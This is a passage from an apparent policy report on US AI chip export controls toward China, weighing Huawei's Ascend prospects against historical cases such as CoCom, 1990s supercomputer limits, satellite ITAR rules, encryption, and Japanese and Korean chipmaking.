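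Huawei could still supply a few symbolic projects abroad. A national data centre with 10,000 Ascend chips would take less than 1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, and Beijing could subsidise it. Huawei would also find new markets easier to enter, because a government building its first AI data centre has no CUDA code to abandon. Foreign engineers on such a project would report faults and write kernels. But Huawei would need many more of these engineers, in several countries, before CANN became a normal choice for developers outside China.

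### Chinese models as a route for Chinese chips

Chinese open-weight models have spread abroad much further than Chinese chips. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese and American researchers use Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. American developers also adopted them quickly, although growth levelled off earlier in the United States than in China. American patents, however, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models without disclosing it because lawyers see a risk in naming them.

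The controls may also have helped Chinese open models spread. Around major American policy announcements, the number of copies developers made of Chinese language-model projects to work on rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. This is a short-term correlation, and Chinese labs were releasing popular models in the same years, so it does not show that the controls caused the shift.

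Chinese models can become popular abroad without increasing sales of Chinese chips. DeepSeek V4, for example, also ran well on Nvidia's chips from the first day. Someone in Brazil who downloads Qwen will probably run it on Nvidia hardware, so for now Chinese models add to the demand for Nvidia's chips. That would change only if Chinese labs released models that ran much better or more cheaply on Huawei's Ascend chips and left Nvidia's users to close the gap themselves. But the labs would lose many foreign users by doing so.

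Tuned models do remove one objection to buying Ascend chips, that they will have nothing good to run. Huawei can offer chips, software and a strong model together, which may appeal to governments that distrust American suppliers. Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models overnight in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face in November 2026. The purchase would give Nvidia, which makes CUDA, control of a site where developers around the world find Qwen and DeepSeek.

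### Licences and the American offer

The November 2026 rule gives many buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil a reason to look for other suppliers, because they now need an American licence for advanced AI chips. They cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying AMD's advanced chips, which the rule also covers, or foreign-made servers containing American chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content, at least where the seller knows that the chips will serve restricted Chinese customers.

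The easiest response for most of these buyers is to rent from an American cloud company, which the rule exempts from that requirement. So in the short run the rule probably moves business from local data-centre owners to American ones and keeps local developers on American chips. Local owners may resent this, and some may ask Huawei for a quotation, perhaps only to strengthen their licence applications.

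The US government is also trying to make American AI more attractive to foreign buyers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. This programme conflicts with the licence rule in the five countries, where the same department promotes American chips and requires most local firms to apply for them. The two policies conflict less if the aim is for foreigners to use American AI in data centres that American companies own.

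That arrangement leaves out governments that want to own the hardware. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, European satellite makers won customers in a similar position by offering products without American parts. Huawei could make the same offer, but BIS's warning about Ascend chips would still apply to the buyer, and Huawei would have to divert chips it now sells in China. A Malaysian company that fails to get a licence in 2027 will probably find few Ascends for sale. By 2029 it may find many more, if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects and Huawei can make more chips than Chinese buyers want.

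## Earlier export controls and what followed

The United States has restricted exports of computers, satellites and software many times since the late 1940s. Where buyers could find another good supplier or build the product from uncontrolled parts, the controls became much less effective within a few years, and American firms sometimes lost customers too. The US lead lasted where buyers could do neither. AI chips mostly resemble those cases, but China is a far more capable target than the Soviet Union was.

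### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which listed goods its members would not sell to communist countries. It began with seven members and eventually had 17, including Japan. No treaty bound them, so every decision had to be unanimous, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress. Sweden and Switzerland were not members and could have supplied some of the listed goods, but they cooperated informally.

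CoCom filtered computer sales more than it stopped them. A firm could ask for an exception, and in 1977 members refused only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, but American firms also made many of the requests, because they were often the preferred or only supplier of computers. The value of approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

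Washington also relaxed the limits to keep its allies' support. It let Britain sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*. In 1984 members agreed to raise the permitted computing power by half, which probably allowed sales of some IBM 4300 machines, according to the news report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. The American limits on chips for China similarly allow sales of slower products and restrict faster ones.

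In 1951 Soviet engineers finished the first stored-program computer in continental Europe, two years after the British had one. But the country then made few machines, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). It built perhaps 3,000 of one important model and its successor over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

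The gap was still wide three decades later. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory, four to six years in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks, and projected that the overall lead would grow slightly. Non-communist firms shipped 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and Soviet factories made only a hundredth to a thousandth as many. This low volume slowed Soviet learning, because mass production quickly shows which manufacturing steps ruin chips.

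It is much harder to say how much of this lag CoCom caused. The CIA's list of reasons for it omits export controls and consists almost entirely of Soviet failings, such as rigid planning, excessive secrecy, poor customer support and managers with no reason to take risks. Yet the same analysts thought the Soviets could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, if they obtained complete factories or detailed production knowledge from the West or Japan. In an earlier paper, the CIA credited the controls with keeping such production technology out of Soviet hands, but judged that even with Western help, Soviet industry might by 1975 make only a copy of a computer that American factories had mastered in 1964.

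In December 1976, a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory it had built for the Soviets in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, a durable type that suited military computers. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of capacity. The CIA relayed reports attributing the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. SMIC has had no such difficulty with its imported machines.

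In the history thesis *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that Western controls and Soviet choices together widened the Soviet bloc's computing gap with the West. In 1967 the United States began allowing licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet leadership moved money from domestic computer research to buying and copying foreign designs, which tied Soviet progress to Western firms. The CIA also expected the bloc's commitment to IBM's designs to lengthen its lag, which had been about seven years in the mid-1970s.

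The Soviet case is the best historical support for selling China weaker chips, because access to older foreign technology persuaded Moscow to give up much of its own research. But Moscow chose to do so, and Beijing has so far chosen the opposite by blocking most H200s. Soviet planners also had little confidence in their own computer industry, whereas Chinese officials can point to Huawei.

American suppliers lost some business with friendly countries because of the controls. Seymour Goodman, who later led a National Research Council study of the rules, said European executives often told him that the paperwork for reselling American components had led manufacturers to choose Japanese ones (*U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*). The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) still ranked the American computer industry first in the world in areas such as systems engineering,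 but saw stiffer competition from Europe, Japan and newly industrialising countries. Soviet computers seldom crossed even the borders of the Eastern bloc, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, so CoCom never produced a rival Soviet ecosystem.

Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked on the whole, though it leaked badly. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets computerised controls for machine tools, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Soviet ministries also wasted much of what they obtained by bidding against each other for the same machines. A truck factory, a military plant and the state tourism company might all pursue the same IBM computer. Chinese local governments and companies have hoarded chips in a similar way, but Beijing is trying harder to coordinate them.

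### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

After the Cold War, Washington wanted to keep fast computers away from weapons laboratories in countries such as China and Russia without blocking ordinary sales. It required an export licence for computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress, traces how this threshold rose. From 1996 onward, the figures below apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China.

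| Date set or announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials had little choice but to raise it if they wanted to avoid licensing ordinary goods. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, ten to thirty times as fast as a 1992 "high-performance computer".

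Buyers could also exceed the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster, without importing any controlled machine. Congress's auditors at the GAO called the system ineffective for this reason in *Export Controls* (2000). Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the threshold for China was 28,000. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said clusters were harder to run than to build, because users without a vendor's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. The lack of vendor software therefore slowed the switch to clusters but did not prevent it.

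Foreign competition mattered less than the computer industry suggested. When the Clinton administration raised the threshold in 1996, it relied on a Stanford University study that described computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as available worldwide and impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study offered no empirical evidence for this. It also found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the market abroad, and that Japan, Germany and Britain, where the main rivals were based, had similar controls. The two audits are compatible because allied governments could control finished supercomputers, but nobody could control the sale of personal computers.

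American computer makers kept their lead. In the early 2000s IBM and Sun/Cray led the market, followed by Japan's NEC. China bought too little to strengthen or weaken that lead much. In 2001 it took $957.5 million of American computers and components, about 3.5 per cent of such exports.

The controls did less to limit the target countries. After the 1996 change, seventeen American computers were illegally shipped to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. China returned a Sun Microsystems computer after American officials reportedly found it at a military research institute in Changsha.

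Presidents also struggled to explain why each new threshold was safe. GAO asked for better analysis when the limit rose in 2002 (*Export Controls*) and was still dissatisfied in 2006, after officials had replaced MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops (*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*).

BIS has since addressed part of the clustering problem with its November 2026 rule, which counts the total computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese customers. The limits of the 1990s did not do this. But the pressure to raise thresholds has returned. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent relaxation of the AI chip rules cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. At Nvidia's recent pace of progress, this shortens the gap from roughly six and a half years to two and a half.

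### Intel's processors and China's Sunway TaihuLight

By 2013 China had built the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, from tens of thousands of Intel processors. In February 2015 BIS put the university that built it and three supercomputing centres on its Entity List, and Intel could no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It ran at 93 petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2, and used only Chinese-designed processors.

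The ban did not start the TaihuLight project, although critics of export controls often cite the machine as proof that the ban backfired. Sixteen months is too short to design a new processor, manufacture it and install 40,960 of them, and the Sunway designers had already built a supercomputer with an earlier chip of their own in 2011. The ban may have brought them more money and attention.

The Tianhe-2 upgrade is a better measure of the ban's effect. Its builders had hoped to finish around 2015 and reach about 100 petaflops of theoretical speed. They replaced Intel's accelerators with a Chinese design, and the upgraded machine appeared on the TOP500 in 2018 at 61 petaflops. So the ban delayed the upgrade by up to three years.

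TaihuLight was also less versatile than its ranking implied. The TOP500 test mainly measures arithmetic speed, but many scientific programs depend more on memory. On a test that reflects those programs, TaihuLight reached only 0.3 per cent of its theoretical speed. Its processors were unusual, so scientists had to rewrite their programs to use them well. A state laboratory can pay for such work on a few important programs, but its Sunway chips never became a platform that ordinary companies used.

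Ordinary companies had no need to switch, because Washington had cut off only four institutions. Intel supplied the processors for about nine in ten of the machines on the June 2016 list. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from about $12 billion in 2015 to $20 billion in 2019. The case shows that a narrow ban can speed up one project without the exporter losing its market. The AI chip controls cover the whole country, so Chinese companies have a much stronger reason to write software for domestic chips than they had in 2015.

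### Satellites on the munitions list

In the satellite case, the exporter seems to have suffered most, though analysts disagree about how much of the loss the rules caused. Two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed in the mid-1990s, and American officials feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that moved commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list. From March 1999, the State Department licensed them under its arms-trade rules (ITAR).

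The United States was the only space-faring nation to treat all commercial satellites as munitions, and the only one to control the re-export of foreign satellites that contained its parts. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that the rules did little for security, because some foreign firms sold equivalent satellites. It added that the rules could reduce what Washington knew about other countries' space programmes, since foreign builders avoided American parts.

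American firms lost orders soon after the change. They had won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, between 1995 and 1999. They won 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, an industry column. The Space Review estimated that foreign suppliers had taken more than six orders since 1999, costing the American economy $1.5 billion to $3 billion. It also reported that Arabsat, a satellite operator, ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003 instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared American export rules.

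A later survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which counted launches instead of orders, found that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. Companies in the survey blamed the licensing rules for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1 per cent of the American space industry's revenue.

Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that such studies blamed the rules for too much. The American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The share had fallen furthest in the years when the telecoms crash and the 2001 recession hurt American satellite companies. Hoffner also notes that the industry records revenue when a satellite launches, usually at least three years after the order. Most satellites launched between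 1996 and 1998 were therefore ordered under an earlier period of munitions controls, which makes those years a poor baseline.

The recovery is Hoffner's strongest evidence, but the point about delay also supports the other side. Buyers ordered the satellites of 2002 to 2005 roughly in the years just after the rule change, when Mowry's figures for new contracts fell. Seven months of contracts is a small sample, though, and a few large orders could have changed the share considerably. The rules probably caused part of the early loss, but they did not stop American firms from winning back most of the market.

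In 2002 the French company Alcatel began advertising satellites as free of American parts and therefore of ITAR. By 2013 its successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped the whole line. A State Department investigation found that the best-selling model had contained American parts from suppliers such as Aeroflex that had not obtained the required licences. Huawei's foreign customers would run a similar risk, as BIS made clear in its warning about Ascend chips.

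American satellite firms did not regain the Chinese market. The United States moved commercial satellites off the munitions list in 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China. By then China had developed its own commercial satellite, the DFH-4, and had sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela, whose governments were wary of American rules. Nvidia could end up in the same position, keeping a healthy share of the world market but almost none of the Chinese market, and facing a Chinese competitor in countries that distrust the US government.

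### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys a spy may have to try. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and firms could easily export only products with keys of about 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, a 128-bit one for North America and a 40-bit one for the rest of the world.

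The weak version soon failed, and a limit that had once inconvenienced foreign governments began to expose ordinary shoppers. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit key in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

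Foreigners could write their own encryption software, because the mathematics was public and one good programmer could implement it. Campaigners also printed the source code of PGP, an American encryption program, in books, exported the books legally and scanned the pages abroad. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free implementation of Netscape's security protocol that grew into OpenSSL, later one of the most widely used pieces of software on the internet. In 1999 Lance Hoffman's team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

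The US government lifted most limits on encryption exports in January 2000, when it let firms export retail encryption of any strength after a review. The controls had lost American companies some sales of security products, but those companies still dominated browsers and operating systems. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

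AI models resemble encryption much more than AI chips do. Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, and researchers publish many of the methods. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread quickly for this reason, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's two best models is therefore closer to the encryption rules than the chip controls are. It differs from those rules in that Anthropic keeps its parameters secret, so a foreign programmer cannot rebuild the models from a book, just as no one can make an AI chip from one.

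### Huawei without Google

Huawei has already lost access to one American software ecosystem. In May 2019 the US put Huawei on its Entity List, which cut it off from Google's mobile services, including the Play app store, Maps and many functions that other apps rely on. Huawei could still use the open-source version of Android, but its new phones lacked the store and services that most buyers outside China expected.

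The effect was quite different in mainland China than abroad, because Google's services were already largely unavailable there. Chinese buyers lost almost nothing, and many rallied to Huawei. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, more than the year before. In 2020 its total revenue rose by about 15 per cent in China and fell by about 12 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Those figures include network equipment, which some European governments had begun to restrict.

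Later years are poor evidence of how much losing Google contributed to Huawei's decline. In September 2020 Washington also cut Huawei off from chips made at TSMC, and two months later Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Huawei's shipments then collapsed, but it could not have made enough phones to prevent this even if Google had returned.

Huawei announced its operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and put it on phones in 2021. At first HarmonyOS could run Android apps, so users and developers had little to give up. Huawei removed that ability from a version it released in late 2024, five years after the announcement, once it had persuaded large Chinese companies to write separate apps. AMD similarly imitated CUDA, but it has never been strong enough to drop the imitation.

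In early 2024 HarmonyOS passed Apple's iOS in China, with 17 per cent of phone sales to 16, according to Counterpoint Research. Its world share was 4 per cent, nearly all of it from Chinese sales, since China buys roughly a quarter of the world's smartphones. A large home market was enough to support a new operating system, but did not make it attractive abroad, where users would have had to give up Google's apps.

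CANN could follow the same path, but it has a harder start. HarmonyOS did not have to replace Google's services in China because Chinese app developers had never depended on them, whereas Chinese AI labs depend on CUDA. Huawei also had tens of millions of loyal phone customers and could update many of their existing phones to HarmonyOS, but it has to manufacture more of its scarce Ascend chips for each new CANN user.

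### Where AI chips fit

| Controlled product | Other sources of supply | Exporter afterwards | Target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers for the Soviet bloc | Mostly allies inside CoCom | Kept its lead, lost some sales to Japan | Three to ten years behind in 1985 |
| Supercomputers, 1990s | Uncontrolled parts everywhere | Kept its lead | Could exceed the limits with clusters |
| Intel chips for four Chinese institutions | Chinese state laboratories | Revenue in China grew | Fastest machine in 2016, little commercial use |
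| Satellites | Europe, Israel, later China | Lost share, then recovered outside China | Makes and exports its own |
| Encryption | Programmers in 35 countries | Kept its main markets | Obtained strong encryption |
| Google's services for Huawei | Huawei itself | Lost Huawei's users abroad | Strong system at home, weak abroad |

The computers that CoCom controlled and the supercomputers of the 1990s came from the same American industry, and allied governments cooperated in both cases. But by the 1990s millions of people were buying fast processors in desktop computers, so no government could keep the parts from anyone who wanted to build a cluster. Rapid technical progress therefore helps the exporting country only while the newest generation is not sold to ordinary consumers.

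AI chips are closer to the CoCom case, because all the EUV machines and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory come from a few firms in the United States and allied countries, and neither is sold at retail. The nearest equivalents to the desktop computers of the 1990s are Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards, which Chinese companies already buy in large numbers. If these cards keep improving, BIS will have to choose, as its predecessors did, between restricting an ordinary product and letting the limit become ineffective.

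Allied cooperation is weaker than it was under CoCom, which met continuously in Paris. Galeev and Sastry point out that the United States had its coalition in place before transistors spread through telecommunications, and now has to build one in the middle of the race. The satellite case suggests that imposing stricter controls than allies do can be costly, although no European or Japanese company currently sells a rival to Nvidia's best chips, as Astrium did to Lockheed Martin's satellites.

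Software dependence alone did not determine the outcome in any of these cases. Dependence on Google hurt Huawei abroad but not at home, where users had never relied on Google. Users of clusters had more work to do because of software dependence, but it did not stop them. CUDA will probably keep foreign developers with Nvidia even if Chinese developers leave, just as Google's services kept foreign phone buyers with other brands.

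The main weakness of the Soviet comparison is that China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry note that China controls materials the chip industry needs, such as rare earths, sells technology all over the world, and recruits engineers from ASML and TSMC. The Soviet Union had none of these advantages. The CIA also blamed most of the Soviet lag on planning failures, which might have kept the country behind even without CoCom. If so, none of these cases shows export controls alone holding back a capable industrial country for decades.

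## Attempts to build a national chip industry

Japan and South Korea caught up with the United States in memory chips during the 1980s and 1990s while buying foreign tools and selling to foreign customers. The Soviet Union had much less access to either and stayed behind. China's programmes before 2022 did best when they were most open to foreign firms, but the controls have since partly cut off access to those firms. Two recent restrictions suggest how far a country can get without such access. In 2019 Japan restricted three materials that Korean chipmakers needed, and in 2022 the United States put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on its Entity List.

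### The Soviet copies of IBM

In a 1966 report on a future family of Soviet computers, engineers at a Moscow computer institute listed advantages of IBM's System/360, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The Soviet government announced the project, Ryad, in 1967. Five allied countries joined in 1969, when the planners apparently settled on IBM's design, according to the CIA.

The Soviet Union modeled its Ryad computers on IBM's largely because of the software. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* explains that Moscow hoped to save time and money by following IBM, whose customers had already written many programs. Earlier Soviet computers did not use IBM's eight-bit bytes, so they could not easily exchange data with IBM machines. Ryad was therefore an attempt to join IBM's ecosystem without buying its computers, much as AMD imitates Nvidia's CUDA today.

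Adapting copied software still took a lot of labor. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, a manager of the project recalls having too few experienced staff to adapt IBM's programs and hiring large numbers of new graduates to do it.

The IBM system that Ryad copied was also becoming outdated. IBM introduced System/360 in 1964 and began replacing it in 1970. The CIA found Ryad at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production still several years away. Later in the 1970s, Time described the Ryad machines as close copies of the 360 that were still the most advanced computers in general Soviet use.

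Soviet factories also copied Western chips, including Intel's 8080 and 8086 processors. An engineer can photograph a chip layer by layer and redraw its circuits, but the photographs don't show the temperatures, gases and cleaning steps needed to make most chips on a wafer work. Soviet factories made too few chips to work out these details quickly. The CIA (1985) observed that they also lagged in computer-aided design, partly because they lagged in computers. Soviet ministries had to take what the factories delivered, so factories rarely lost customers over bad products.

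### Japan and Korea in memory chips

Japanese firms trailed American ones in the first generations of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. In 1976 the Japanese government and five electronics companies formed a research association for very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting far more transistors on a chip. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, the project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. For four years, researchers from the rival companies worked in one laboratory on problems the companies did not regard as competitive, such as printing finer patterns.

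Japan passed the United States in 64-kilobit DRAM in 1981 and held about 80 per cent of the whole DRAM market in 1987, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. METI credits the project, but Japan's telephone company had started its own VLSI programme a year earlier, and demand from American computer makers also helped. They needed more and more memory and bought it from Japan because it was reliable. Because they could have bought elsewhere, Japanese factories faced pressure that Soviet factories never did.

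The laboratory also had American lithography machines to study. Nikon built a prototype for the project and was selling its own lithography machines by 1980.

Japan's government research projects worked less well after its chip industry slumped in the 1990s. Officials launched a series of projects modelled on the VLSI project (Fujimura, 2009, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*), but Japanese memory makers kept losing ground to Korea, and the last large one, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012.

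Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983 with a chip design licensed from Micron and production technology from Japan's Sharp. It bought American and Japanese machines, hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States, and covered years of losses with money from its other businesses. An American trade agreement with Japan pushed up memory prices after 1986, which helped Samsung survive, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker. Chips made up 24.4 per cent of South Korea's exports in 2025, according to AMRO (2026), a regional economic research office.

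The DRAM market was easier to enter than the market for AI chips. DRAM chips of the same type are interchangeable between makers, so an American computer company could move an order to NEC or Samsung without rewriting any software, and neither firm had to overcome a software ecosystem like CUDA.

### China before the controls

China's Project 908, which began in 1990, was meant to equip a factory in Wuxi with a modern production line using licensed American technology. Approvals, purchasing and construction took about seven years, by which time the leading factories were several generations ahead. Project 909, which began in 1996, went faster because the state released the money early and Japan's NEC supplied the technology. Its Shanghai factory was making memory chips by 1999, but their prices collapsed in 2001 and the factory turned to simpler products, such as chips for identity cards.

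SMIC, founded in 2000, came closest to the Korean pattern. Its founder, Richard Chang, had built factories for Texas Instruments. The company hired experienced engineers from Taiwan, took foreign investment and made chips for foreign customers. It twice settled lawsuits in which TSMC accused it of stealing trade secrets. In late 2019 SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips, about four years after TSMC reached a comparable process. In those years it could buy almost any tool except EUV machines, so part of its present lag predates the controls.

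Government funding grew much faster than the industry's skills. The Big Fund, which Beijing set up in 2014 to invest in chip companies, started with 138.7 billion yuan ($20.6 billion), and by 2017 local governments had set up funds worth about 333 billion yuan more. METI estimates that Chinese chip firms received subsidies, not counting the investment funds, worth 1.3 to 4.1 per cent of their sales between 2009 and 2017, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for Japanese firms around the time of the VLSI project.

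HSMC, a company founded in Wuhan in 2017, never sold a chip and became the best-known failure. Its backers had no record in chipmaking, but they promised to invest 128 billion yuan, hired a former head of research at TSMC as chief executive and bought an advanced DUV machine from ASML. When cash ran short, they pledged the unused machine to a bank for a loan. The local government took over in late 2020, and the staff lost their jobs a few months later.

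| Programme | Foreign tools | Customers | Exports | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Ryad, from 1967 | Restricted | Ministries without a choice | Mostly within the bloc | Steady, from the state |
| Japan's VLSI project, 1976–1980 | Open | Japanese and American computer makers | Large | Mostly from companies |
| Korean memory, from 1983 | Open | American computer makers | Large | Conglomerates that covered losses |
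| China, 1990–2022 | Mostly open, except EUV | Free to prefer foreign chips | Some, mainly through SMIC | Large but uneven |

All four were trying to catch up with an industry that kept advancing. Japan and Korea could keep up because they bought each new generation of tools as it appeared, and their customers told them quickly when a product was not good enough. China before 2022 had the tools but few domestic customers who wanted its chips. Since then the controls have partly reversed this, giving Chinese chipmakers willing customers but fewer tools.

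### Japan's curbs on Korean chipmakers

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that exporters would need a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography prints on; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible displays. Japan cited weak Korean checks on resale as the reason. But South Korea's supreme court had recently ordered Japanese firms to compensate victims of wartime forced labour, and Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, later linked the curbs to that ruling in a memoir. Japan agreed to lift the curbs 44 months after announcing them, according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

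Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's sales of the three materials to Korea with its sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. They estimate that hydrogen fluoride exports fell by 96.8 per cent in the first quarter of the curbs. Exports of the other two barely changed, because Japan had restricted only part of each category. The restricted photoresist, mainly for EUV lithography, made up less than 1 per cent of its category by quantity. In December 2019 Japan also began to allow three-year licences for some photoresist sales.

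Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* uses Korean trade figures to track Japan's share of Korean imports to 2022. The 2019 figures include six months of the curbs.

| Material | Japan's share, 2019 | Japan's share, 2022 | What replaced Japanese supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | Imports from Taiwan and the United States, then Korean producers |
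| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | Mostly a Japanese firm's venture in Belgium |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Partly Korean producers |

Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride within months. On 2 January 2020 the Korean government announced that Soulbrain, a chemical company that Samsung had funded, could mass-produce it at the purity that chipmaking needs. Korea's total imports of the chipmaking grade fell from $159.5 million in 2018 to $72.9 million in 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. Japan had supplied about $67 million of the 2018 total, so imports from other countries must also have fallen, by about $20 million or more. Other foreign suppliers therefore did not fill the gap for long. Korean production is the most likely explanation for most of the fall, though lower prices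 or existing stocks may account for some of it.

Photoresist was much harder to replace. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold, mainly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests that Korean buyers had switched to the costly EUV type. These imports came from a joint venture between a Belgian institute and JSR, one of the Japanese companies that the curbs affected, so Korea was still buying Japanese technology. A tenfold rise from 2018 would make Belgian sales equal to about 9 per cent of Korea's total photoresist imports that year, enough to explain most of the fall in Japan's share. Korea's own producer, Dongjin Semichem, did not begin mass production until the end of 2022. SemiMedia (2025), whose figures seem to cover a narrower category, reports that Japan's share fell from 93.2 per cent in 2018 to 65.4 per cent in 2024.

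The evidence on polyimide is too inconsistent to support firm conclusions. According to figures in Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult*, Japan's share after 2020 was about 90 per cent, nearly three times the share in the table. The table's figure probably covers many films that Japan never restricted.

The curbs hurt Japanese suppliers. Morita Chemical, which had sent more than 90 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride exports to Korea, could not ship there for six months, and its annual profit fell by 90 per cent. After the curbs ended, Japan's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports recovered only to a little over 20 per cent in 2023, about half its 2018 level. As in the worked example of lock-in, many buyers who had been forced to switch did not return. Japan kept most of the photoresist market, where buyers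 had never had to switch.

Some production also moved to Korea. Makioka and Zhang found that investment roughly tripled in 2020 at four Korean chemical firms and doubled in 2019 at the Korean subsidiaries of four Japanese firms. The groups are small, and Makioka and Zhang treat the result as suggestive. The Korean government also promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years for 100 materials and parts, then extended the list to 338.

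Even so, Korea remains dependent on Japanese suppliers at the leading edge. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* reports that Korea makes more of its general-purpose materials at home but returns to Japanese suppliers as its processes advance. SK Hynix, the world leader in high-bandwidth memory, still relies on Japanese materials and equipment to stack the memory chips, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025).

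Korea had an easier task than China has now. Japan acted alone and usually required a licence rather than refusing sales, and American, Taiwanese and Belgian suppliers were free to help. Korea's experience is therefore close to a best case for replacing a material.

### YMTC after its listing

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones and storage drives when the power is off. Manufacturers raise its capacity by stacking memory cells in more layers. State investors founded the company in Wuhan in 2016, and by 2022 it had reached 232 layers, matching the world's leading manufacturers. That October BIS restricted tools for making NAND with 128 or more layers, and Apple reportedly dropped a plan to use YMTC's chips in iPhones. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December.

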